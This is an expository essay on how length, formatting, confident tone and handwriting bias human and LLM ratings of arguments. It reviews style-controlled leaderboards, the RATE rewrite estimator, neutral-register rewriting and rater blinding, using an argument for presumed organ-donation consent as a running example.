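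If Vera always writes more than Tom, the table loses its first two rows, and the analyst has to guess how she would do at equal length without any questions on which their answers were equally long. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) raises this objection to AlpacaEval's length-controlled score. In one of its experiments, training made a model's answers 1,883 characters longer on average, and the researchers suspected that this made the score inaccurate. They suggest prompting such a model for some shorter answers. This error is most likely to affect an author who is thorough on every question.

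### Do longer texts really contain more?

In some real datasets, length and quality are almost as hard to separate as they are in Vera's. For *JudgmentBench* (2026), researchers generated texts of deliberately different quality and asked people to compare them. The longer text was the better one in 99.3% of the comparisons, while the human judges picked the better one only 66.9% of the time. Always choosing the longer text would have beaten the judges, but only because the better texts came out longer. The rule would fail on a bad text that someone had padded.

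Exam marking is a less artificial case, because a marking guide lists what an answer should contain. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, had two language models, each at three levels of reasoning effort, answer 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams and then mark one another's answers. Longer answers to the same question scored higher, with a correlation of 0.6 to 0.7, but writers who wrote more did not score higher than other writers. This is probably because an answer gets longer when its writer covers more of what the question asks, while some writers use more words for everything.

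Style control would handle that pattern badly. It estimates the length coefficient from how each writer's results vary between questions, and here that coefficient would be large. It would then use the coefficient to adjust for each writer's usual length, so a naturally wordy writer would lose points for a habit that had never gained them any.

LLM judges don't reward length alone either, at least when the padding is crude. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 compare its own ordinary answers with altered versions. Answers pasted three times in a row won less than half the time, as did long answers padded with loosely related detail. When the researchers asked for more or less detail, the detailed answers beat the ordinary ones and the concise answers lost. They concluded that longer answers win mainly because they contain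 more information.

Yet their remedy was a benchmark, AdapAlpaca, that compares each answer with a reference answer of about the same length. For Vera, this means looking only at the row where she and Tom write equally long texts, and there she wins 15 of 30 votes. Matching lengths removes her lead, just as the regression does.

The amount of information in an answer is also a poor guide to whether the answer is right. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) tests LLM judges on answers to questions about images. The more informative answer was misleading in 32% of the original cases, and the judges were right more than 65% of the time. When the researchers rebalanced the data so that the more informative answer was misleading in half the cases, accuracy fell to slightly above chance. Voters who count reasons without testing them would have the same weakness, which doesn't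 appear in Vera's example because it assumes that every reason is good.

### The French study of 137,113 votes

The largest test of these questions comes from Compar:IA, the French government's counterpart to Arena. The paper *compar:IA* (2026) describes it as a public service that collects preference data, mainly from French speakers. It had gathered over 250,000 votes by February 2026.

Zilinskas and colleagues analysed the French-language votes in the July 2026 release, leaving out ties. Their main analysis covers 137,113 votes on 116 models. They measured only the text voters could see when voting, and added presentation terms to a Bradley–Terry model much as LMSYS had done. Their list of features is longer and includes vocabulary variety, which they measure as the share of different words in a sliding window of 50 words, because the share over a whole text falls automatically as the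 text gets longer.

The table shows how much the odds of winning rise with a one-standard-deviation difference in each feature. The last column uses the 127,092 votes for which every measurement was available, and is the only one that includes length and vocabulary.

| Feature | Fitted alone | With the other formatting features | With length and language as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
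| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emojis | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |
| Length | | | +8.3% |
| Vocabulary variety | | | +16.8% |

A 19% rise in the odds turns an even contest into a 54% win rate, so none of these effects is huge by itself. The over-control argument depends more on how far the estimates shrink when related features are added to the fit, as the estimate for lists did on Arena. The smaller sample doesn't explain the fall in the last column, since the estimate for bold on those same votes was +20.4% before controlling for length and language. By the last column, the effect of lists is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Controlling for the number of good reasons, if anyone could measure it, might shrink the remaining estimates further.

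Apart from bold text, vocabulary variety has the most stable effect, and it is nearly unrelated to length. An answer that names particular laws, places or objections uses more different words than one that repeats itself, so vocabulary variety may reflect content as well as style. Zilinskas and colleagues avoid the word "richness" for this reason. Subtracting the effect of vocabulary variety from ratings seems especially likely to remove some of the effect of content too.

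One standard deviation of extra length raised the odds by 44.6% among answers shorter than the median, but by only 6.3% among longer ones. We would expect this if the first few additions are usually the most useful, or if voters notice length less in a long text.

The effect of bold varied by subject. It was largest for politics and government, where bold raised the odds of winning by 63.7%, enough to turn an even contest into a 62% win rate. Law and justice came next at 43.9%, and the figure across all subjects was 22.3%. None of the 14 reported subjects is ethics, and politics is probably the closest to moral argument. Putting the key terms in bold may make a long answer that sets out several parties' positions easier to use, or voters who can't check an answer may go by how organised it looks. The researchers warn against reading much into the order of the subjects, because the estimates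 for smaller ones are uncertain. The effect for society and social issues was also only 21.6%, close to the overall figure.

With all the features in the model, bold raised the odds by 15.8% when the user had sent one message but by only 3.1% when the user had sent several. The effect of vocabulary variety fell only from 16.2% to 13.7%. If bold made an answer better, we might expect it to keep helping in longer conversations, so this result counts somewhat against the second view. Voters may instead use bold as a cue until they have seen how a model follows instructions and responds to corrections. But users chose whether to continue, and those who did may have asked different questions or received better answers.

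### Does the adjusted ranking track ability better?

Adjusting for formatting alone left the ranking mostly unchanged, though Mistral Large fell from 3rd to 24th. Adjusting for everything moved 36 of the 116 models by ten ranks or more. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, which formats heavily, dropped 48 places, and the more concise GPT-5.3 rose 43. On the live leaderboard in July 2026, switching on style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st. This jump isn't independent evidence that style control corrects the ranking, because the belief that GPT-5.3 is the better model comes from other evaluations.

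Zilinskas and colleagues therefore compared the rankings with benchmarks that don't depend on voters, as Huang's group had done on a smaller scale with ten chatbots. If the controls remove quality, the adjusted ranking should agree with the benchmarks less than the raw one does. The team measured agreement with Spearman correlations, mainly against the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

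| Benchmark | Models compared | Raw ranking | Formatting control | Joint control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 |
| LiveBench (mixed tasks) | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.358 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (visual puzzles) | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 | 0.303 |
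| SciCode (scientific programming) | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 | 0.336 |
| Aider Polyglot (programming) | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 |

Formatting control lowered the correlation on all seven benchmarks, and joint control, which also adjusts for length and language, lowered it on six. The over-control argument predicts this pattern, but the evidence is weak. Formatting control changed the correlation on the Epoch index by −0.014, with a 95% interval from −0.079 to +0.054, and the intervals for the other six benchmarks also include zero. The seven drops are not independent, because every comparison uses the same votes and the same adjusted ranking. Joint control changed the Epoch correlation more, by −0.081, but that interval also includes zero, though barely (−0.199 to +0.005).

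The comparison with Arena's rankings gave a different result. Formatting control moved Compar:IA slightly closer to all four Arena rankings tested, though again within the margin of error, and joint control moved it further from all four. Agreement between two groups of voters may only mean that they share tastes.

Even a clear fall in the benchmark correlations would be weak evidence about moral arguments. The benchmarks measure what a model can do, and a model that answers graduate-level physics questions may still write "he agreed" where it should have written "he would probably have agreed". They also mostly check whether a result is correct rather than whether a reader can follow the explanation, so they don't test the claim about clarity.

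Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side, and stating what the adjustment may remove besides bias. Vera's lead would be 100 points in the raw ranking and zero in the adjusted one, so readers would learn that her whole advantage was associated with length. Publishing both numbers is more honest than publishing either alone, but it doesn't tell readers whether she had more to say. The researchers write that arenas would have to vary an answer's presentation while keeping its content the same to find that out.

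## Third view: only rewriting an argument separates content from presentation

Varying an answer's presentation while keeping its content the same requires rewriting it, and proponents of a third view hold that no list of counted features can replace this step. Headers and tokens are easy to count, but fluency and confidence depend on how every sentence is worded. An analyst could have an LLM grade each text for confidence and add the grades to the regression, as Arena did with tone. But that would be over-control if better arguments also tend to sound more confident.

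Rewriting should treat Vera, the thorough author in the earlier example, more fairly. If the rewriter keeps every reason and cuts only padding, her arguments stay longer than Tom's and she keeps her lead. A rival who had only padded his text would lose the padding and any votes it had won him.

### What confidence and fluency do to raters

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) ran an early experiment on confidence in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They had five language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. In hidden instructions, they asked the models to sound cautious and unsure, asked them to sound authoritative, or said nothing about tone. Crowd workers marked the answers that contained factual errors, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves.

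| Instruction about tone | Answers with factual errors, according to crowd workers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The assertive answers had the most errors of the three groups, yet crowd workers flagged the fewest errors in them. But the instructions changed the content of the answers as well as their tone. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims that could be wrong, and the models refused 24% of requests when told to be cautious, against 3.5% normally (the table leaves out refusals). So the experiment can't show that raters would have treated the same claims differently in another tone. Answers that crowd workers rated as more assertive also got higher overall quality scores (a correlation of 0.68), but Hosking and his colleagues couldn't tell whether assertive answers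 were better or whether good answers merely seemed more assertive.

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) comes closer to holding the content fixed. GPT-4o inserted a phrase such as "I am confident that" or "I'm not sure" into existing answers to factual questions, and people checked and corrected the edits. LLM judges then decided whether each answer was correct, with the right answer provided for reference. GPT-4o, as a judge, accepted 92.7% of GPT-4's correct answers in their plain form, 91.2% with a confident phrase and 73.7% with an uncertain one. A small Llama 3 model's acceptance rate dropped from 95.0% to 47.8% when the answers sounded unsure, while GPT-4 Turbo's hardly changed. All of these judges date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

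The judges did not reward declared confidence. When GPT-4o had to choose between a correct and an incorrect response to an instruction, it chose correctly 93.3% of the time if neither contained a phrase expressing confidence or uncertainty. This fell to 90.9% if the correct response contained a confident phrase, and to 88.3% if it contained an uncertain one. But the long argument for presumed consent doesn't contain the phrase "I am confident". It sounds sure because its doubtful claims are unqualified, and inserting phrases doesn't test that kind of confidence.

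The phrases barely affected human raters in the same study. Three groups of three people each judged 100 answers, and their accuracy was 87.3% for both the plain and the confident answers and 87.0% for the unsure ones. These raters had the right answer in front of them, whereas Hosking's crowd workers had to look the facts up, which may explain why Hosking's result was different. Confidence probably sways people most when checking takes effort. If so, it should sway raters of moral arguments more, since they have no reference answer and must find bad inferences themselves.

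Fluency can also affect an automated judge's ratings. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a short film review with many misspelled words. A reward model, which developers train to predict human preferences and then use to train chatbots, gave the review a score of −7.6. After an LLM had rewritten it twice, the review said the same thing in almost the same words without the typos, and it scored −5.6. The researchers had not asked the LLM to correct the spelling. Unrequested changes like these make it hard to use rewriting to measure the effect of one feature, and their method works around this problem.

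### Why a single rewrite gives a biased estimate

Suppose we want to know how much a judge's score depends on a confident tone. Confident and cautious texts may differ in other ways, so comparing their average scores doesn't isolate the effect of tone. We could instead have an LLM rewrite each confident text in a cautious tone and compare the scores before and after. But the LLM also corrects typos and tidies the formatting, so the "after" score includes a reward for those changes.

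The problem is easier to see in symbols. Let *W* be 1 if a text is confident and 0 if it is cautious. Let *Z* stand for everything that a rewriter leaves alone, such as the topic, and ξ for the things it may change by accident, such as spelling. Reber and colleagues assume that the judge's score splits into two parts:

R = a(*W*, *Z*) + b(ξ)

The quantity we want is a(1, *Z*) − a(0, *Z*), averaged over the texts. A confident draft starts with its author's own accidental features, ξ₀. The cautious rewrite has the rewriter's, ξ₁. Subtracting the second score from the first gives

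[a(1, *Z*) − a(0, *Z*)] + [b(ξ₀) − b(ξ₁)]

The second bracket is the error. Using more texts doesn't shrink it, because an LLM that always fixes typos shifts the scores in the same direction.

The remedy is to rewrite the cautious version back into a confident one, which gives it a new set of accidental features, ξ₂, and to compare the two rewrites with each other:

[a(1, *Z*) − a(0, *Z*)] + [b(ξ₂) − b(ξ₁)]

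The comparison no longer includes the original draft, and both texts now contain changes introduced by the rewriter. If ξ₁ and ξ₂ follow the same distribution, b(ξ₁) and b(ξ₂) have the same average, so the error cancels over many texts.

This argument depends on two assumptions. First, the rewriter's accidental changes must come from the same distribution whichever way it is rewriting. It can make different mistakes each time, but it mustn't tend to fix more typos when it makes a text cautious than when it makes one confident. Second, the judge's reaction to those changes must not depend on the trait under study or the topic, which is what adding a and b together means. For example, the judge mustn't penalize typos more in confident texts. Reber and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions, the estimate is correct on average and converges to the true effect as the number of texts grows.

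### The estimator, with numbers

RATE stands for Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators. It computes one difference, *d*, for each text:

- For a confident original, *d* = R(rewritten as cautious, then as confident) − R(rewritten as cautious).
- For a cautious original, *d* = R(rewritten as confident) − R(rewritten as confident, then as cautious).

The estimated effect of confidence is the average of *d* over all the texts.

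In an invented example, a judge rates four arguments, adding 0.5 points for a confident tone and 0.8 for an LLM's polish. Three of the arguments are confident drafts that deserve 5.0 points on their content, and the fourth is a cautious draft that deserves 6.0.

| Draft | Original | First rewrite | Rewritten back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident (three of them) | 5.5 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Cautious (one) | 6.0 | 7.3 | 6.8 |

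The three methods give different answers:

- Comparing the original groups gives 5.5 − 6.0 = −0.5, so confidence seems to cost half a point.
- Comparing each original with its first rewrite gives 5.5 − 5.8 = −0.3 for the confident drafts and 7.3 − 6.0 = 1.3 for the cautious one. The average of the four is 0.1.
- RATE gives 6.3 − 5.8 = 0.5 for the confident drafts and 7.3 − 6.8 = 0.5 for the cautious one. The average is 0.5, which is correct.

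With two drafts of each kind, the single rewrite would also have given 0.5, because the polish would have lowered two of the differences and raised the other two by the same amount. The single rewrite's error therefore depends on the mix of texts, so it is easy to miss.

Reber and colleagues tested the method on whether a film review begins with a vowel, a trait that should make no difference. They put typos only into reviews that began with a vowel. As they added more typos, the ordinary comparison and the single rewrite both made an opening vowel look increasingly harmful, while RATE's estimate stayed near zero.

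They then applied RATE to reward models that are in use. The effect of length was much larger in the ordinary comparison than under RATE, and they suggest that the models' "length bias" may be mainly an artefact of poor measurement. If that holds for other judges, analysts who subtract a large length coefficient from LLM judges' scores are subtracting too much.

But length is hard to change on its own. The researchers told GPT-4o to lengthen or shorten answers and "change *nothing* else". One answer listed "smaller form factors" among the advantages of solid-state drives. After GPT-4o lengthened the answer and then shortened it again, the final version included the explanation that the drives are smaller than hard disks and ideal for compact devices. The model had added reasons, and some of them remained after the shortening. Estimating the effect of length from such rewrites therefore also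 captures the effect of the added reasons.

Confidence raises the same difficulty in moral arguments. To make the terse argument for presumed consent sound confident, a rewriter would have to remove "if most adults here would want to donate" or state it as a fact, and either change would make it a different argument. Reber and colleagues acknowledge that rewrite quality has no ground truth, and they judged their rewrites by reading them.

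### Measuring a bias is different from producing a text to score

RATE can show that a judge gives half a point for confidence, but it doesn't show which of two particular arguments is better. With neutral-register rewriting, raters score new versions of the arguments instead of the originals.

The second use needs a much better rewriter. In RATE, a mistake in one text does little harm if the mistakes balance out over thousands. But if a neutral rewrite drops a condition from someone's argument, that argument gets a worse score, and errors in the other rewrites don't correct it.

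One lesson of RATE does carry over, which is to compare rewrites only with other rewrites. Every argument, even one that is already plain, should go through the same rewriter. Otherwise, as with a single rewrite, an argument may gain or lose votes just because a model has tidied it.

### Published prompts for neutralising peer reviews

In *Who Wrote It Is Not Enough*, Zou, Ansari and colleagues (2026) published a set of neutralising prompts for another purpose. They wanted to determine whether a person or an LLM had come up with the idea behind a sentence in a scientific peer review, regardless of which wrote the words. To stop detectors from relying on style, they had GPT-4o rewrite the LLM-written sentences in their test set in two stages.

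The first stage keeps the criticism and removes signs of who wrote it. The prompt forbids the first person, abbreviations, formal openers, emphatic adjectives, the passive voice, informal punctuation and modal hedges such as "may" and "might". Sentences must be 12 to 25 words long. The second stage reduces each sentence to a plain statement of its core idea in 12 to 18 words, with no recommendations, evaluations or comparisons. In one example, advice to add ablations (experiments that remove part of a system to see what it contributed) becomes "Ablation experiments are absent from the paper."

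The prompts mostly worked. In the test set written by GPT-4o, the share of sentences with modal hedges fell from 23.9% to 0.5% after the first stage, and formal transitions fell from 10.9% to zero. The passive voice fell from 13.9% to 3.2% but rose to 8.9% in the second stage, although both prompts included an instruction not to use it.

After the rewriting, detectors' scores on a measure that balances false alarms against misses fell from about 90% to about 60%. Zou and colleagues conclude that the detectors had been exploiting style. Some of the fall may reflect lost content, because a rule against recommendations and comparisons removes some of the reviewer's opinions. Zou and colleagues left the sentences written by people unchanged to keep them genuinely human. That suited their purpose, but a rating study that did the same would be comparing rewrites with originals.

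### A neutral register for moral arguments

A version for moral arguments can keep most of the first stage, but it needs different rules about hedges and recommendations:

1. Before any rewriting, someone lists the argument's conclusion, premises, conditions and replies to objections, along with the words that set their strength, such as "may", "must", "most" and "if".
2. The rewriter restates every item in its original order, in plain sentences of at most 25 words, without formatting, first-person remarks, stock openers or emphatic adjectives.
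3. It keeps the listed words of strength, and any recommendation or moral verdict, as they are.
4. It adds, merges, corrects and drops nothing on the list, even if a step is plainly wrong.
5. The same model, with the same instructions, rewrites every argument in the comparison.

Keeping the original order is a concession to the second view, because a rewriter that reorganised a muddled argument would credit its author with work they hadn't done.

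These rules barely change the terse argument for presumed consent. The rewriter splits the only sentence longer than 25 words, so the condition about objecting becomes its own sentence: "This holds as long as objecting is easy and everyone knows how."

The long one changes more:

> Patients die on waiting lists every week, and people bury organs that would have saved them. Presumed consent ends this loss and respects individual autonomy completely. When asked plainly, the great majority of people say they would donate. Their consent already exists, and legislators only have to recognise it. When a surgeon removes the organs of a man who never registered an objection, she carries out his will, because he agreed to donate as surely as if he had signed a card. Critics who object that the state is seizing bodies have misunderstood the policy, because nobody loses a right by receiving exactly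 what he chose. Presumed consent protects autonomy and saves lives, so any society that cares about either must adopt it.

The rewrite cuts the boast about how clear the answer is, because it comments on the question without supporting the argument. It also changes "waste" to "loss" and no longer says that the critics "complain" or that anyone gives a "gift". It is about 15 words shorter.

The rewrite still sounds very confident, because most of the argument's confidence was in its claims. The words "completely", "as surely as if he had signed a card" and "must" express how strong those claims are, and the second is part of the false step. So the rewrite can only correct the ratings of people who were swayed by the boast and the loaded words. A rater who doesn't notice the move from "would donate" to "agreed" in the original may well miss it here too.

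### When "may" and "must" are content

The published rule against modal hedges would damage these arguments by changing what they claim. An author could repair the long argument by writing "he would probably have agreed". A rewriter that removes hedges would change this to "he agreed", which restores the original fallacy, and raters would then mark the author down for the rewriter's mistake. The terse argument could also lose its "would", which would turn a supposition about what most adults would want into a statement about what they do want.

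The rule against recommendations is worse still. If a rewriter treated the long argument's last sentence the way the prompt's example treats the advice about ablations, "any society that cares about either must adopt it" might become "some societies do not have presumed consent". Nobody disputes that, and it isn't a moral claim. The rule can work for peer reviews because a reviewer's advice often rests on a fact about the paper, such as a missing experiment.

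"Must" also has two meanings here, and neither use is for emphasis. In the terse argument it means that the state cannot avoid following some default, while in the long argument it means that societies ought to adopt the policy.

Some hedges are only style, such as "it might perhaps be suggested that". A workable test is whether removing the hedge changes what would refute the sentence. A man who never thought about organ donation is a counterexample to "he agreed" but not to "he would probably have agreed", so that hedge has to stay. Removing "it might perhaps be suggested that" usually leaves the same counterexamples.

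This also affects the evidence on confidence. The 2024 test of LLM judges treated phrases of uncertainty as separate from correctness. That is reasonable for trivia, where "I'm not sure, but the answer is 53" is right if the answer is 53. But in a moral argument, the dispute is often over how sure the author is entitled to be. A judge that lowers its score because an author hedges may be biased, or it may have assessed the strength of the evidence differently.

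### How language models change arguments

Huber and Niklaus (2025), in *CLEAR*, studied what language models do when told to improve an argument. They compared student essays and very short argumentative texts with the models' rewrites on 57 measures. A model told to restate the arguments neutrally might change them less, but the results still show what a model does without that constraint.

On the longer texts, the models merged sentences more often than they made any other kind of edit. Llama 3.1, the strongest model in the study, averaged about three to eight merges per essay, depending on the dataset. An automatic classifier also labelled fewer sentences as premises after rewriting, almost nine fewer per essay in one dataset. Two premises merged into one sentence count once, and Huber and Niklaus think merging explains much of the drop, so the essays may have lost fewer than nine reasons.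 The classifier was also only 77% accurate. But merging can easily drop a condition attached to one of the original sentences, and counting premises can't detect that.

Llama also invented references when an essay already cited some, put headings on paragraphs, and sometimes added bullet points. Style control tries to subtract these features, so a careless rewriter could put back formatting that someone wanted to remove.

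Another worry is that a rewriter will repair a bad argument. In the one case that Huber and Niklaus describe, Llama neither explained nor cut an essay's claim that GPS trackers could confuse a self-driving car into driving down stairs. But a more capable model might well notice such faults and change "he agreed" to "he would have agreed" without saying so. Raters might then rightly prefer the repaired argument, and a researcher who still classed it as the less sound of the pair would record their votes as errors.

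Two reviewers who didn't know which text was which preferred the model's version 79% of the time, though they agreed with each other on only about 66% of the texts. The rewrites may have been better, or the reviewers may have just liked their style. Either way, rewriting gives an argument an advantage, which is a practical reason to rewrite both arguments in a comparison.

Rewriting both texts is fair only if the rewriter treats them alike, and in the *CLEAR* study the models didn't. They lengthened the very short texts by about 40% and shortened the others by between 5% and 37%. They also merged more sentences when the original was longer, with a correlation of 0.64. A rewriter like this pulls arguments towards a middle length by adding details to short ones and removing details from long ones. When length is the trait under study, this also breaks one of RATE's assumptions, because the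 accidental changes depend on the length of the original.

Rewriting gives every argument the rewriter's style, and no style suits all arguments equally well. Short, flat sentences suit an argument made of separate reasons, but they make an argument that depends on several nested conditions harder to follow. LLM judges may also prefer text they rewrote themselves, since the 2024 study of uncertainty cites earlier work in which LLM judges favoured their own outputs. The model that rewrites the arguments should therefore not also judge them.

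### Auditing a rewrite

The list made before the rewriting is the obvious place to start an audit. *TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) proposes a standard record for the reasoning of AI agents, and its headings for the claim, evidence, warrant, qualifier and rebuttal would suit this list. The warrant is the assumption, often unstated, that connects the evidence to the claim. Chang and Chang have not yet tested their design, but the headings come from established argumentation theory. In the long argument, the warrant is that people who say they would donate have thereby consented, which the original never states outright. If the rewrite states it, the argument's weak point is exposed and the raters are no longer judging what the author wrote.

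The next check is to compare the two texts sentence by sentence, looking for additions (anything in the rewrite that doesn't follow from the original) and omissions (anything in the original that doesn't follow from the rewrite). Zou and colleagues did the first half of this when they labelled their data, using GPT-4o to judge whether each sentence in three models' paraphrases of human peer reviews followed fully, partly or not at all from the original review.

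Between 2.1% and 6.9% of the sentences followed only partly, depending on the model. Another 5.5% to 8.8% did not follow at all, though this figure is uncertain, because the researchers' training set, built from the same kind of paraphrase, contains hardly any such sentences (57 out of 50,000 for GPT-4o). GPT-4o can also mislabel sentences. But even the lower rates are troubling for whole arguments. If 2% of sentences add something new, and these errors are spread at random, then 18% of ten-sentence arguments contain at least one, and at 7%, 52% do.

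Planting a difference gives a sharper test. An auditor can write two versions of the long argument, one with "he agreed" and one with "he would probably have agreed", and send both through the rewriter. A reader who sees only the rewrites should be able to tell which came from which version. If the reader can't, the rewriter has either removed the fault from the flawed version or added it to the sound one. The same test works for "most" and "all", or for a condition that only one version includes.

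As a further check, RATE suggests putting a finished neutral text through the rewriter again. A text already in the common style should come back almost unchanged, and a judge should give it the same score. If the score changes, the rewriter is still altering something that affects the judge's rating, and the arguments haven't all reached the same register.

People who have seen the originals can do these checks, but they shouldn't also rate the arguments, because they would remember which text was the polished one. They can correct failed rewrites by hand and record the number and kinds of failures. This takes more work than discarding the failures, but discarding them would leave too many simple arguments in the set, because arguments with many conditions are the most likely to fail.

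## Fourth view: the rater should be blinded and guided by a rubric

Rewriting an argument takes a lot of work and can change what its author said. Supporters of a fourth view leave the text alone and instead change what raters know about it, which questions they answer, and how much time and training they get. Much of the evidence comes from essay marking, because teachers and examination boards faced this problem long before people began ranking chatbots.

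### What handwriting and spelling do to a mark

*It Is More Than Just the Message* (Graham, Harris and Hebert, 2011) describes a 1927 experiment in which teachers marked four average compositions by high-school students, two in good handwriting and two in poor. Two months later the teachers marked them again with the handwriting swapped. The neat versions scored 9 points higher.

Graham and colleagues then combined the results of 17 papers, nearly all of which gave markers the same text in two or more versions. For each feature, the table shows how many standard deviations lower the version with that feature scored, and the percentile to which the researchers estimate a paper at the 50th percentile would drop.

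| Feature | Experiments | Effect on the mark (95% interval) | New percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor handwriting, school pupils | 5 | −1.03 (−1.29 to −0.76) | 10th to 22nd |
| Poor handwriting, college students | 4 | −0.39 (−0.75 to −0.04) | 23rd to 48th |
| Grammar errors | 5 | −0.56 (−0.77 to −0.36) | 22nd to 36th |
| Typed instead of handwritten | 7 | −0.48 (−0.64 to −0.32) | 26th to 37th |
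| Spelling errors | 5 | −0.38 (−0.56 to −0.20) | 29th to 42nd |

Handwriting is a clearer case than length because copying a paper out neatly can't add a reason to it. Controlling for handwriting therefore can't remove any of the paper's quality from its rating.

In 12 of the 19 experiments on handwriting, spelling and grammar, markers were asked to score the content but still gave lower marks to the untidy or misspelled version. Asking raters about content therefore doesn't by itself keep presentation out of their scores. But hardly any of these markers had been trained. The experimenters also planted many errors, misspelling 3% to 13% of the words in most of the spelling experiments, so the results don't show how many mistakes it takes to affect a mark.

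### Retyping the scripts

One remedy is to have someone type out every script before marking. This resembles the later practice of neutral-register rewriting but is safer, because a typist only has to copy the words. Powers and three colleagues tested typing in 1994 and found that typed essays scored lower than the handwritten originals, even though neat handwriting raises marks and typing would be expected to do the same.

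Russell and Tao (2004), in *Effects of Handwriting and Computer-Print on Composition Scores*, repeated the test with essays from grades 4, 8 and 10. They typed each essay into a word processor, keeping all its errors, and no marker saw the same essay twice. In grade 8 the handwritten essays averaged 16.1 out of 20 and the typed copies 13.9. The gaps in the other two grades were 2.0 and 1.4 points.

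Part of the explanation is that print makes mistakes easier to see. Two readers marked errors in 30 of the essays and found an average of 4.7 spelling mistakes in the handwritten versions and 8.2 in the typed ones. In interviews, some markers also said they expected typed work to be a finished product, or that seeing a pupil's handwriting made them more sympathetic.

So retyping removes the difference between tidy and untidy writers but also lowers marks. That does little harm if every script is typed, although pupils who spell badly probably lose more than others. If an examiner marks typed and handwritten scripts together, the typed ones are at a disadvantage.

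It also isn't clear which marks were right. The readers noticed about one confusing passage per printed essay, but only about one for every four handwritten essays. If those passages were confusing, the handwriting had been hiding a fault. A plain rewrite of a moral argument might likewise help raters notice a bad step they would otherwise miss.

The medium on which raters read seems to matter less. *Effects of Mode of Presentation on Essay Scores* (Powers and Farnum, 1997) again found a slight advantage for handwriting, but no difference between marking on screen and on paper.

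### Training the markers instead

In a second study, reported in *The Influence of Computer-Print on Rater Scores*, Russell and Tao (2004) gave some markers extra training. Eight people, nearly all of them teachers, received the usual three hours of training and marked 60 grade 8 essays in four formats. Four others then received extra training, in which they read about the earlier findings, marked the same essays in both formats and discussed why their marks differed. Their trainers also suggested keeping a mental count of mechanical errors and thinking about what was influencing them before settling on a score.

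| Training and format | Topic development (out of 12) | English conventions (out of 8) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual, handwritten | 8.85 | 6.45 | 15.30 |
| Usual, typed | 8.03 | 5.98 | 14.02 |
| Usual, typed in a handwriting-style font | 9.10 | 6.65 | 15.75 |
| Usual, typed with spelling corrected | 8.37 | 6.47 | 14.83 |
| Extra, handwritten | 8.78 | 6.28 | 15.07 |
| Extra, typed | 8.73 | 6.48 | 15.22 |

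The gap of 1.28 points between handwritten and typed essays disappeared with the extra training. This is the best support in the essay research for changing the rater rather than the text, but the experiment was small. The four markers knew what the researchers were looking for, so they may have raised the typed essays' scores to compensate without reading them any differently. They also agreed with one another slightly less about English conventions than the other markers did.

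Researchers could train raters of arguments in the same way. Raters might score the original long argument for presumed consent, score the neutral version some weeks later, and discuss any difference. This would take two texts and an afternoon of work, whereas rewriting every argument in a dataset would take months. But the essay markers only had to learn to discount a typeface, and discounting a confident tone is probably harder, because some of the confidence is part of the claim.

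### Hiding the author, the machine and the side

Changing what raters know is separate from training them. Graham and colleagues cite Sheppard (1929), who described three things a marker might do with a badly presented script: give up partway and award a low grade, read to the end and think less of it, or not read it and give the grade he thinks the student deserves. Anonymous marking, in which a number replaces the student's name, prevents only the last, because the marker no longer knows whose script it is.

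People use "blinded" for hiding several different facts, and each one removes a different bias.

| What raters aren't told | Bias this can remove | What may give it away |
|---|---|---|
| Who the author is | Credit or blame for the author's reputation | Handwriting, pet phrases, mentions of the author's other work |
| Whether a machine wrote the text | Distrust of machines, or deference to them | Stock phrases, formatting, an even tone |
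| Which side the author takes | Favour towards the rater's own side | The conclusion |

None of these stops raters from rewarding presentation. LMSYS measured a preference for length and formatting among voters who didn't know which model had written each answer.

Blinding can also fail. When Cooper and colleagues began rating critiques of philosophical positions, raters could see where each critique came from. The team soon hid this information, calling it an obvious confounder, but reports that raters can often tell the source anyway, for instance when an LLM wrote the critique. Models wrote 478 of the 951 critiques, and a disproportionate number of those were weak. A rater who recognises a model's prose therefore has good reason to expect a poor critique, and may not read it closely enough to notice if it is good.

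An LLM judge could use the same clue. The researchers suspect that a judge could do well on their dataset in "meaningless ways", by learning which styles go with high or low scores. They also wrote some of the critiques themselves, and no procedure can hide a critique's source from its writer.

Experiments on whether people prefer AI answers to moral questions also depend on hiding which answers came from a machine, and style can reveal this. Rewriting every text in one register would hide the source better, but then raters would no longer be judging the original words. A researcher who leaves the texts unchanged can at least ask raters to guess the source of each one after scoring it. If their guesses are no better than chance, the blinding worked. If they are mostly right, the researcher can check whether scores went down when a rater suspected a machine.

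### Raters who already agree with the conclusion

Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether one accepts its conclusion. A supporter of presumed consent may find arguments for it stronger than they are, and hiding the author doesn't prevent this, because the bias comes from her own opinion. It is also very hard to hide which side an argument takes, since the argument has to state its conclusion.

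One way to hide which side an argument supports is to change its subject and keep the inference. The faulty step in the long argument would then read: "Most people say they would be glad to lend a neighbour a ladder, so anyone who has never refused has agreed to lend his." Hardly anyone has strong feelings about ladders, and the mistake is easy to see. But this tests only the inference, not whether the original premises are acceptable or whether consent means something different when a life is at stake.

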